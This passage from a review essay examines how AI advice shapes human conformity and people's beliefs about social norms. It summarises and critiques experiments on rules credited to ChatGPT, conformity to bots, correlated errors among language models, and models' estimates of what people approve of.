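In both of these experiments, people could have followed the advice because they thought it was right. Testing whether an AI can also create a sense of obligation requires an instruction that people have no practical reason to follow. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) used such an instruction in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*. Their 977 American participants each saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents apiece, and one coin vanished every second until they pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus after 12 seconds, so following it cost $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

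Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and half read that another participant from the same online platform had chosen it. In the first group, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the second. A further test ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction. Both groups also had the same expectations about how many others would follow the rule and how appropriate others would think doing so was.

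Suri and colleagues then asked participants what they would do if they knew how many others disapproved of breaking the rule and how many followed it. The answers could affect participants' pay.

| Share who would comply | ChatGPT's rule | A person's rule |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20% of others disapprove of breaking it | 43.9% | 44.3% |
| More than 80% disapprove | 73.9% | 79.6% |
| At most 20% of others follow it | 43.7% | 47.1% |
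| More than 80% follow it | 65.9% | 69.6% |

Both kinds of norm mattered, and approval mattered somewhat more. The comparison is imperfect because participants always answered the questions about disapproval first. Asking the same person about every level may also have exaggerated both effects by making it obvious what the researchers were varying.

Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow participant (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale). In both groups, people who felt closer to whoever had set the rule said they would comply more often at any given level of approval or compliance. Closeness did not reliably predict whether they had followed the rule when doing so cost them money. The ASHAs' fondness for the chatbot that sounded like a colleague may have had a similar effect, but this is speculation because nobody measured closeness in Rajasthan.

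The experiment shows that crediting a rule to an AI does not weaken it, but not that people accept an AI as an authority. The human comparison was an anonymous stranger with no more standing than ChatGPT. In both cases human researchers had put the rule on the screen, so participants may have been complying with the researchers. A rule also differs from advice because it cannot be correct or incorrect in the way a vaccination schedule can.

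### How the predictions fare

The threshold model predicts that a norm supporting the advice will make people follow more of it, both right and wrong. The results for the peer story fit this prediction. With the peer story, workers followed 94% of the wrong advice, compared with 55% with the neutral wording. They followed 86% of the right advice with the peer story and 84% with the neutral wording, which left little room for an increase.

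The results for the authority wording contradict the idea that norms only move the threshold. The wording cut the share of wrong advice that workers followed from 55% to 8%. If it had done this only by making them more reluctant, they would have followed about 30% of the right advice, assuming the strength of their own checks follows a bell curve. They actually followed 90%. In the model's terms, the wording must have improved *e*, the worker's own check, and not just changed *n* or *s*. It worked like a norm of checking, although it did not ask anyone to check. This agrees with the prediction that checking can reduce over-trust without increasing under-trust when people have the means to check.

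There is at most weak support for the prediction that norms matter more when people are unsure. Compared with neutral wording, peer statistics raised over-trust by 2 points on clear questions and 27 on ambiguous ones, while the story raised it by 34 points on clear questions and 47 on ambiguous ones. These differences between question types could be due to chance, and the authority wording had the same effect on both types.

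Focus theory predicts that when two norms conflict, people will tend to follow the one they are reminded of. One ASHA's account fits this prediction well. She knew from experience that some families will not listen, but the official voice reminded her of her training and her duty to try anyway. A single interview can't establish the effect, and the study did not include a reminder without advice.

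Social pressure should matter less in private. Participants in Suri and colleagues' experiment took other people's disapproval into account even though nobody could punish them, which suggests that many had adopted the norm of rule-following as their own. The experiment had no public condition, so it didn't measure how much an audience would have strengthened this effect.

### Choosing a voice for a chatbot

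Wadhwa and colleagues recommend that a chatbot use peer stories while a worker is exploring a topic, then switch to an official voice with a citation when she is about to give a dose or refer a patient. They also suggest combining the two, so that an answer describes what a peer did and adds that the guidelines require the same. No trial has tested these designs, and a story that makes people accept almost any advice could cancel the caution that the guideline prompts.

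A chatbot that sounds official whenever the stakes are high would also sound official when it is wrong. The experienced workers in Rajasthan caught nearly all of its mistakes, but others may not. It would be safer for the chatbot to cite a guideline only when it has retrieved the relevant passage, and to show that passage next to the advice. The citation would then appear more often with correct advice than with wrong advice, and a worker who had never learned the guideline could read it for herself.

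## When the group that agrees is made of machines

If four chatbots all recommend giving the BCG vaccine at birth, a health worker can treat their agreement as evidence that the advice is right. She might also feel uneasy about being the only one to disagree, even though no chatbot will think less of her for it. Human majorities influence people in both ways, and researchers have studied whether groups of machines do too.

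Earlier experiments used robots, animated characters and simple computer programs. Zhong and colleagues, who cite work by Hertz and Wiese among others, report that computers and robots sway people's answers most when a task is difficult or time is short. When the right answer is obvious, as in Asch's line-judging task, the results are mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a robot version of Asch's experiment, by Brandstetter and colleagues, in which people did not significantly conform, and a different one, by Salomons and colleagues, in which they did. Animated characters and robots have generally needed human-like features, such as a realistic gaze, to sway people on such tasks. People who can see the answer for themselves don't need anyone else's evidence, so pressure is the main thing that could sway them. These results therefore suggest that machines influence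 people more through information than through pressure.

### Equally accurate humans and AIs

Zhong and colleagues tried to measure the two influences separately. In their first study, 60 Americans played an assistant physician deciding whether patients had appendicitis or diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. For each of 52 cases, they saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three clinicians, some human and some AI. Each symptom and each clinician's diagnosis pointed to the correct disease two-thirds of the time, and the researchers told participants that each clinician had independent information. Participants gave a diagnosis and their confidence in it, and earned more for correct diagnoses and realistic confidence.

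The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave to each source, using the equation

log-odds of appendicitis = *b* + *w*₁ × own symptom + *w*₂ × human advice + *w*₃ × AI advice.

Each clue again counts as +0.69 if it points to appendicitis and −0.69 if it points to diverticulitis, and *b* is any general leaning towards one disease. Someone who followed probability theory exactly would give every source a weight of 1. Participants gave their own symptom a weight of 1.41, human advice 1.00 and AI advice 0.87.

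Suppose the symptom points to appendicitis and two clinicians diagnose diverticulitis. The chance of diverticulitis is then 67% according to probability theory. The estimated weights, leaving out *b*, imply that a participant would put it at 60% if the clinicians were human and 56% if they were AIs. Participants therefore preferred human advice only slightly, and they overweighted their own information much more than anyone's advice.

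Zhong and colleagues measured informational influence by how much people's confidence rose as the evidence grew. Average confidence in the likelier diagnosis rose from 45% when the evidence was balanced to 80% when it was strongest. It rose about as steeply with AI advisers as with human ones, although the test could rule out only a large difference. The researchers measured normative influence by how much more weight people gave one adviser than another who was equally accurate. By this measure, humans had more influence than AIs.

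But the extra weight given to human advice may not have come from social pressure. Participants may have doubted that the AIs were as accurate as the instructions claimed. They may also have thought of several AIs as a single system, in which case the second and third would deserve less weight. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Participants gave human advice a weight of 1.00, which its accuracy justified, so the gap could equally be described as mild algorithm aversion rather than excessive deference to humans.

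The preference disappeared in a second study, in which 50 people saw three advisers of one kind disagree with one adviser of the other. This time a bar chart showed every source's accuracy, which ranged from 56% to 99%. Participants gave their own information a weight of 0.72 and gave human and AI advice a weight of 0.30 each. They followed the majority 75% of the time when its members were more accurate than the lone adviser and about 32% of the time when they were less accurate, whether the majority was human or AI.

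Zhong and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figures drew attention away from who was giving the advice. The participants also seem to have found the task confusing, since they chose the likelier disease 68% of the time whether its probability was 56% or 99%. They gave all advice so little weight that a preference for humans of the same relative size as before would have been only about 0.04, which a study of 50 people could have missed. Still, three AIs appear able to sway people as much as three humans when people can see how accurate the advisers are.

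### One AI and an obvious answer

A single AI can also lead people to give answers they could see were wrong. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small paid tasks online. The workers classified images that people could classify perfectly without help, yet many of them followed an AI's wrong recommendations. An earlier version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), reports three studies with 1,085 people. Workers in those studies followed the wrong recommendation on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, and they were more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when the same recommendation came from humans.

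Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI statistically explained part of this over-trust. Liel and Zalmanson interpret the discomfort as normative pressure, which they trace to the legitimacy that algorithms have in workplaces and in society. If so, the pressure may come from people, since a worker could reasonably suspect that a client who supplies an AI's labels wants them accepted. Almog's freelancers, who expected an evaluator to mark down reliance on AI, relied on it less, but they too may have been giving the client what they thought the client wanted.

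The link with discomfort is a correlation. Workers who doubted their own eyes would have felt uneasy about disagreeing and followed the AI more, even without social pressure. The effect of the stakes is more informative. Workers followed the AI less when they thought their decisions had a large impact on real life. If they had believed that the AI saw better than they did, higher stakes should have made them follow it at least as much. The drop makes more sense if they were avoiding discomfort or saving effort, because both matter less when a mistake could hurt someone.

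In two other experiments, people relied more on an AI than on other people. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a news article a human had written and then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or from another student. They moved their own estimates further towards GPT-4's than towards the other student's. Students relied more on GPT-4 than on linguists in one wave of the experiment, and more on the linguists in another.

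In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) gave 154 people word puzzles, followed by advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or from the consensus of other people. Participants changed their answers 31% of the time after the algorithm's advice and 18% after the crowd's. The algorithm group also ended up with fewer correct answers, 66.5% against 79.7%, which Bogert and colleagues present as a drawback of algorithmic advice.

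The published counts suggest that the gap in accuracy instead existed before anyone received advice. By those counts, the algorithm group started with about 59% of its answers right, compared with 73% in the crowd group, and advice raised accuracy by about 7 or 8 points in both. The algorithm group therefore had more wrong answers to change. Among answers that were wrong at first, people changed 68% after the algorithm's advice and 60% after the crowd's, a much smaller gap than the 31% against 18% across all answers. The paper's analysis still finds that people changed more answers after the algorithm's advice when it accounts for whether the first answer was right.

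In Zhong and colleagues' first study, by contrast, human advice counted for slightly more, but the researchers had told participants that humans and AIs were equally accurate. Without that information, people have to guess how accurate an adviser is, and they may assume that a machine is better at labelling images or spotting machine-written text. Their preference for the AI would then be informational, and telling them that the advisers are equally accurate would remove it.

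### A unanimous group of bots

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports a closer equivalent of Asch's experiment, run at Heidelberg University in the summer of 2022. In it, 72 students answered 23 general-knowledge questions and six questions about their opinions on economic policy, then answered them again after seeing the answers of three bots. The bots had nicknames and computer-generated faces, but the instructions clearly identified them as bots. They agreed with one another on 20 of the general-knowledge questions and all the opinion questions.

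For factual questions, the conformity score was

(switches to the bots' answer ÷ chances to switch to it) − (switches away from the bots' answer ÷ chances to switch away).

The average was 63.4%. Random guessing can't explain this, because a student who guessed afresh among the five options would move to the bots' answer a fifth of the time and away from it four-fifths of the time, for a score of −60%. But students had only 10 seconds per question in the second round, half as long as in the first, which gave them less chance to think for themselves. They had also learned that the bots decided about as well as average people, so three matching answers were some evidence for a student who had no idea. Consistent with this, students who had done worse in the first round conformed more. The score counts right and wrong bot answers together, so it can't show whether the students over-trusted the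 bots.

For opinions, the score was the distance a student moved towards the bots divided by the initial distance between them, and it averaged 22.9%. The two scores measure different things, so they don't show that bots are about three times as influential on facts as on opinions.

The paper attributes the change in opinions mainly to normative influence, because questions about economic policy have no correct answer. Some of the change could be regression to the mean, a drift from extreme answers toward milder ones. This drift would look like conformity in the half of the students whose bots took an opposing view, and like resistance in the half whose bots took a more extreme version of the student's own view. The two halves did not differ reliably, which suggests that drift was not the main cause, although a sample of 72 could easily have missed a moderate difference.

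A larger gap in the design is that no group of students saw the same answers from humans. The experiment shows that people move towards three unanimous bots, but not whether they would have moved further towards three people. It is also unclear how many students still thought of the others as bots. When asked afterwards to describe them, about 90% did not mention that they were bots, and some described personalities or political views. They may have forgotten, or thought it too obvious to mention. If they had forgotten, the experiment partly measured conformity to what students took to be other people.

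*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) tested whether adding more chatbots increases social pressure. In the experiment, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. Everyone received the same arguments in the same order, so the additional chatbots added no new arguments. When the chatbots disagreed with the participant, three chatbots moved the participant's opinion 0.51 points towards theirs on a six-point scale, while a single chatbot moved it slightly the other way. Five chatbots were not reliably more persuasive than one.

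Participants reported feeling more obliged to agree when there were more chatbots. For self-driving cars, for example, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 3.1 with one chatbot and 3.8 with five. When asked directly about pressure, 3% reported some with one chatbot, 12% with three and 20% with five. One participant felt "like an outsider" after the chatbot hosting the discussion announced that the other three agreed. But few people felt this way, and the announcement probably contributed.

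The number of chatbots did not affect the paper's measure of informational influence. That measure used statements such as "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", which someone who gave in to pressure could also endorse, so we can learn little from it about whether participants took the chatbots' agreement as evidence.

Reasons may matter more for a machine than for a human group. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas like the trolley problem, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The others first heard unusual answers from people on a video call, from a supposed AI, or from a supposed AI that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. Four of the six confederates on the video call answered before the participant. The AI was a set of recordings.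 By the paper's measure, the AI that gave reasons had nearly as much influence as the human group, which gave none, while the AI without reasons had clearly less.

This would fit the idea that people go along with a human group partly to avoid standing out but need an argument from a machine. However, the comparison is between a group of people and one AI, which differ in number as well as in kind. The measure is also confusing, because Venerina and colleagues treat closeness to their reference answers as conformity, yet those answers come from the control group, whose views the human group and the AI were meant to contradict. If that description is accurate, the ranking would be reversed.

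### Different meanings of normative influence

These experiments appear to disagree about whether machines exert normative influence, but they measure different things under that name.

| Experiment | What counts as normative influence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Extra weight for one adviser over an equally accurate one | Slightly more for humans than AIs, then no difference |
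| Liel and Zalmanson | Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI | Accounts for part of the over-trust |
| *Social Conformity to Bots* | Movement on questions with no right answer | 22.9% of the possible distance |
| *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* | Feeling obliged to agree | Stronger with five chatbots than with one |

The first two results are compatible. If people feel just as uncomfortable contradicting an AI as contradicting a human, that discomfort will add the same weight to both advisers' advice, and Zhong and colleagues' measure will show no difference between them. Conversely, someone who believes that humans are more reliable will give human advice extra weight without feeling any discomfort. Zhong and colleagues' first study therefore does not show that AIs exert little pressure, nor does Liel and Zalmanson's show that they exert as much as people do.

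In the threshold model, discomfort is part of the social cost *s*, while extra weight could come from *s* or from the user's beliefs about accuracy. Deutsch and Gerard's method of comparing public and private answers would separate social cost from beliefs about accuracy better than measuring either discomfort or weight. It would also help show whose disapproval people have in mind. If the discomfort disappears in private, that would suggest people are concerned about a human audience, such as a client or an experimenter. If it persists, it could be a social habit that people carry over to machines, as the line of research called Computers Are Social Actors proposes, or doubt about their own answer.

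### What agreement among language models is worth

If people do treat agreement among AIs as evidence, it matters how strong that evidence is. Suppose each of four chatbots is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent and all four agree, the odds that they are right are 256 to 1. If they always give the same answer, the odds are 4 to 1, as for a single chatbot. Even if they share an answer only half the time and judge independently the other half, the odds are just 6 to 1, because nearly all their unanimous errors come from the shared answers.

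Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another. When two models were both wrong on a question in the first set, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, while 13% would be expected if they picked wrong options at random. In the second set they did so 60% of the time, compared with an expected 33%.

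Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A user therefore can't ensure that models' errors are independent by choosing the best model from each of several companies. Brand names can also be a poor guide to independence. When one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

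A similar pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. If forecasters are equally accurate and have no shared bias, averaging *n* of them is as good as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. With the average correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models could never bring the total above 1.3. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters and a very large crowd is worth almost 5.

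The true difference between models and people may be smaller than the difference between these figures. The human range comes from other research, not from the same 568 questions. Events that nobody could foresee also make everyone's errors more alike. Two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 70% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked separately. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

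Correlated errors also limit how accurate a vote among models can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A majority for one answer added nothing to the best model's opinion, but unanimity among all 15 models was a good sign that the answer was right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so they can have been unanimously wrong on at most 1.6%. A dissenting model was a reason to check. Agreement among three or four chatbots is a much weaker sign, because a few models can easily share a mistake that a larger group would have exposed.

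### How people use agreement they can see

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to advice from several AIs. In the main study, 260 participants in Japan each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, but the AIs made mistakes on different ones.

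Three AIs improved decisions about incomes and dating slightly more than one did. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. Results for reoffending did not differ reliably, and five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

Agreement made a larger difference than number. The next table covers participants who saw three AIs and whose first answer differed from the majority's.

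| Task | AIs' opinions | Switched to a right majority | Switched to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Two to one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Two to one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Two to one | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity made participants more likely to follow both right and wrong advice, by similar amounts, as the threshold model predicts for any cue that appears with both. A single dissenter among five AIs weakened this effect. In the reoffending task, participants switched to the majority's answer 67% of the time when all five AIs agreed, 38% when one dissented and 21% when two did. The drop with one dissenter was similar in the dating task, but smaller and not statistically significant in the income task.

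Participants had good reason to follow unanimous panels more than divided ones, because unanimous panels were right more often. They also reported little social pressure from the AIs, rating it between 1.1 and 1.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, and the ratings did not rise with the number of AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba point out that in some groups, people who felt more pressure or thought the AIs more intelligent also switched more. But only 3 of the 18 correlations they tested were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In a further study with 88 people, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone changed neither reliance nor accuracy.

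*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people follow agreement even when it carries no information. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers had queried the model three times about each car, with the photographs, with the technical specifications and with both. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

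| Separate verdicts | Shown to participants? | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | No | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agree | Yes | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Disagree | No | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Disagree | Yes | 69.4% | 53.3% |

Seeing the two verdicts agree reduced under-trust by 9 percentage points and increased over-trust by 12.5. Participants' accuracy on these cars still rose by 3.8 points, because the AI was right more often than they were. The figures for wrong advice are imprecise because they come from only eight cars of each kind, but the display clearly increased reliance when the verdicts agreed and not when they disagreed.

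Social pressure is an unlikely explanation here because the two verdicts were parts of one system and did not resemble a group of people. Participants more likely took them for independent opinions. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count. If that holds for AI advice, telling users that several answers come from the same model will not be enough to correct the error.

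A dissenting AI made Tsuchiya and Baba's participants more cautious, but disagreement had no effect on the car buyers. Differences between the displays could explain this. A dissenter in a panel reduces the number of AIs behind the advice, whereas the car buyers still saw a combined verdict, which made the conflict seem settled. They saw nothing on the screen to suggest that a conflict might be a warning, and it was not one in their experiment.

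Tsuchiya and Baba recommend drawing attention to minority views. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement can't reassure people. Regular users would probably learn that the models agree whenever no separate verdicts appear, which could bring the false reassurance back. Another option is to show how often the advice has been right when the models agreed and when they did not. For the used cars, both figures would be 75%, so a buyer who saw them would have no reason to count agreement as evidence.

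## How AI advice changes beliefs about what others do and approve

Advice can change what a user believes about other people even if it never mentions them, and the user may then act on that belief as well as on the advice. But the advice may not change the user's beliefs, or the user may not act on a belief that has changed.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) give reasons why AI advice might affect beliefs about social norms less than a person's advice does, and why it might affect them more. Norms come from human behaviour, so a person may seem a better guide to them. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so people may take its advice to represent what most people think, whereas one person's advice represents only that person's view.

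### Advice about lying for money

Leib and colleagues paid 367 people to write advice for someone who would roll a die in private and report the result for money. Some writers could earn a bonus if their reader reported honestly, and others if their reader reported a six. The researchers trained GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, on these texts and had it write similar ones. They then selected 20 honest and 20 dishonest texts each from the human writers and the model.

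Another 1,817 people read one of the texts, or none, before rolling a die and reporting the number. Each point was worth 50 pence, and one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports would average 3.5, and 16.7% of them would be sixes. The table shows the results for participants who did not know whether a person or an AI had written their advice.

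| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

Dishonest advice increased lying and honest advice did not reduce it, regardless of who wrote the advice. Telling participants who wrote it did not change these results. Those who knew that an AI had written their dishonest advice reported 4.61 on average.

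Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how common it was to report a higher number than the one rolled (the descriptive norm) and how appropriate it was (the injunctive norm). Among those who knew whether the advice came from an AI or a human, people who had read dishonest advice rated lying as more common than people who had read honest advice (76.0 against 66.7) and as more appropriate (33.9 against 26.0). The advice therefore shifted both perceived norms. These shifts did not differ significantly between AI and human advice, but the estimates are imprecise. For the injunctive norm, the data can't rule out a difference between the sources as large as the average shift.

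The similarity between the sources is also less surprising because GPT-J had learned from the human texts. Participants who knew they were reading AI advice also knew this, so they could reasonably have treated the advice as a summary of what other participants would say.

It is less clear that these beliefs caused the lying. Participants gave their ratings after reporting their roll, so someone who had just lied had a reason to call lying common. The beliefs also explain little of the effect. With other factors held constant, each extra point of perceived frequency was associated with a report 0.006 higher, so a shift of 9.3 points would account for about 0.06 of the roughly 0.6 that dishonest advice added to reports. Perceived appropriateness did not reliably predict reports, but how justifiable participants found lying did, so the advice may have worked mostly by giving them an excuse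 to lie.

The writing rules banned numbers but not remarks about other people, so some texts may have mentioned what others do. The experiment therefore can't show to what extent participants inferred a norm from the recommendation alone.

Participants may also have started with a mistaken belief about how often others lie. Those who read honest advice reported about 4.0 on average, half a point more than honest reports would average. Since every lie adds at least one point, no more than about half of them can have lied, yet they rated how common lying was at 67 out of 100. If they meant this as a percentage, they overestimated how dishonest others were, much as students have overestimated how much their peers drink.

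### Recommendations on social media

A recommendation can be a much weaker signal than a paragraph of advice. In *Recommended to you*, Geber and Stahel (2026) showed 1,021 social media users in Switzerland a post about digital immortality, the use of technology such as chatbots to interact with someone who has died. For three groups, a label said the post was recommended by an online friend, by an algorithm, or by an algorithm because it was "most read". A fourth group saw no label. Half of the posts supported digital immortality and half opposed it.

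Participants then rated how common and how approved it was to discuss digital immortality, and to consider it for oneself or one's family, both among the people around them and among social media users in general. The labels had no detectable effect on these beliefs, and people who valued algorithms more did not respond differently. Whether the post argued for or against digital immortality made no difference either. This result is the closest to Leib and colleagues' comparison, and it shows that reading an argument for something does not automatically make it seem more common or approved.

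Geber and Stahel conclude that participants noticed the labels, but many seem to have barely registered them. When asked whether social contacts had recommended the post, the group that saw the friend's label averaged 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 2.0 in the other groups, so even that group leaned towards disagreeing. The "most read" label also describes only what people read, not whether they discuss or use the technology. The result is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that states outright what most people do.

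The second step has more support in this study. People who thought that those around them discussed digital immortality, or approved of discussing it, were more inclined to discuss it themselves. Beliefs about social media users in general were linked to intentions more weakly or not at all. These are only correlations, and people interested in a subject may assume that their friends are too. But if close groups do matter more, a chatbot's remark about the user's own colleagues should have more influence than one about "most people".

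### How well language models know what people approve of

Changing a user's belief about a norm doesn't harm their understanding if the new belief is accurate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately AI models estimate approval in the United States. In a survey, 555 Americans had rated, from 0 to 9, how appropriate 555 combinations of behaviour and place were, such as laughing at a job interview. The researchers asked several models to estimate the average rating for each combination.

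GPT-4.5's estimates missed by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's own ratings were as close to the averages. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by 0.76 to 0.87 points and came closer than at least 98% of participants. The comparison favors the models, however, because they estimated the average while the participants gave their own views. Someone who disapproves of dancing in a park may still know that most people don't mind it.

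The models also shared some of their mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while Americans rated it at 6.4, probably because the Americans thought of hymns and scripture. Claude and Gemini also rated it too low. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. A user who asks a second chatbot about a norm may therefore get the same wrong answer.

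Models are much worse at estimating how approval differs between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with ratings of 150 scenarios by over 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. They also often put the societies in the wrong order, and the average correlation between estimates and ratings was only 0.23 to 0.33.

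These two errors compound. Multiplying the correlation by the relative spread gives the expected change in a model's estimate when real approval changes by one point, which for GPT-5 is about 0.27 × 0.49 = 0.13. If people in one society rate a behaviour one point above the international average, GPT-5's estimate would typically be only about an eighth of a point above its own average. The calculation is rough because it combines averages over very different scenarios. For example, the models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper.

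Asking in the local language helped a little, but it did not help any of the models recover the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey had used the same Arabic text. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings second closest to its United States estimates. A health worker in Rajasthan who asks what people approve of without saying where she lives may therefore get an answer about somewhere else.

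### What is typical and what is ideal

These surveys measured what people approve of, not what they do. A model that reports approval accurately could still mislead a user by presenting it as a description of behaviour. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, argue that models tend to mix the two, so an example meant to be typical shifts towards the ideal.

The study's clearest test uses an invented hobby called "glubbing", so the model has no prior information about it. GPT-4 received the weekly hours of 100 people, averaging about 45, and a grade for each person. Better grades went to people with more hours in one version, fewer hours in another, and hours near the average in a control version. GPT-4 was then asked for either the average or a sample number of hours.

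| Best grades went to | Average reported | Average sample |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Fewer hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Hours near 45 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 reported the average correctly in all three versions, but its samples shifted towards the hours that received good grades. The shift was small when more hours were better and large when fewer hours were better. The prompt favouring fewer hours, given in the paper's appendix, also warned of "serious health risks", which may be one reason for the difference. When asked for "one representative number", the model drifted by about two hours in both directions, and telling it not to pick too high a number did not remove the drift.

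Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested 500 real quantities, such as hours of television a day. They asked for the average *A*, the ideal *I* and a sample *S*, and measured the drift as

α = (*A* − *S*) × sign(*A* − *I*),

which is positive when the sample lies on the ideal's side of the average. In a summary of the research, they report that samples drifted towards the ideal across 15 models, and that the drift grew with model size and with training to follow instructions.

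This part of the evidence is less convincing. The request for a sample used phrases like "number of sugary drinks for a person to consume in a week", which could be a request for a recommendation. In one version, with the model's randomness turned off, every sample was between 2 and 4, whatever the quantity. For the number of calories for a person to consume in a day, the model gave an average of 2,500, an ideal of 2,000 and a sample of 4. The formula counts that sample as drift towards the ideal, although the model was evidently not answering the question. Most of the other ideals were also below the average, so answering "3" to nearly everything looks like drift towards the ideal.

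Training may contribute to the mixing. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people approve of, a step called alignment. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 models before and after this step on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation, which lasted several rounds so that players could build trust or retaliate. The version from before alignment predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

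The aligned models did better on games with a single round, on choices between lotteries, and on the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment makes models predict endorsed behaviour rather than actual behaviour. But their use of "normative" also covers choices that are rational under game theory, which may be quite different from what people approve of. They also measured the probabilities that models gave to each choice, not what a chatbot tells a user about other people. The results make a bias towards approved behaviour plausible, but they don't show that it occurs in AI advice.

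If the bias does carry over, a user could take a model's answer as a description of what most people do when it is closer to what people think they should do. Suppose that half of the health workers in an area vaccinate at birth and nearly all of them think they should. A chatbot that says nearly all of them do it might encourage a worker who delays to vaccinate on time, but it would also hide from a supervisor that half the workers don't vaccinate at birth. Someone preparing for a negotiation could lose money by expecting the other side to be as fair as people think they ought to be.

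The glubbing results suggest that asking for an average or a percentage, instead of a typical person, would be a partial remedy. Asking separately what people do and what they approve of would also help, because a question about what is "normal" could get either answer.

### Figures without a survey

Asking for a percentage brings a different risk, because a model can supply one whether or not anyone has measured it. Strimling and colleagues told the models to write only an estimate, with up to two decimals, and they did so for every scenario. Claude Sonnet 4's answers clustered at a few values, including 3.25, 6.75 and 7.85. A reader who saw only "7.85" could easily take it for a survey result, although the decimals reflected the model's tendency to reuse certain values.

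An unsourced figure can still be accurate. GPT-4.5's estimates of what Americans approve of were good, and for many everyday questions they would be more useful than a guess. But an equally precise figure about a district in Rajasthan could be far less reliable without looking any different. The health workers in Wadhwa and colleagues' study, for example, could not check the chatbot's figures about their coworkers.

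A source would let users check whether the number is real, whom the survey covered, when it took place, and whether it measured what people do or what they think is right. Without a source, a chatbot could still give an estimate, provided that it labeled the number as an estimate and did not attribute it to the user's colleagues.

### When a claim changes the norm it describes

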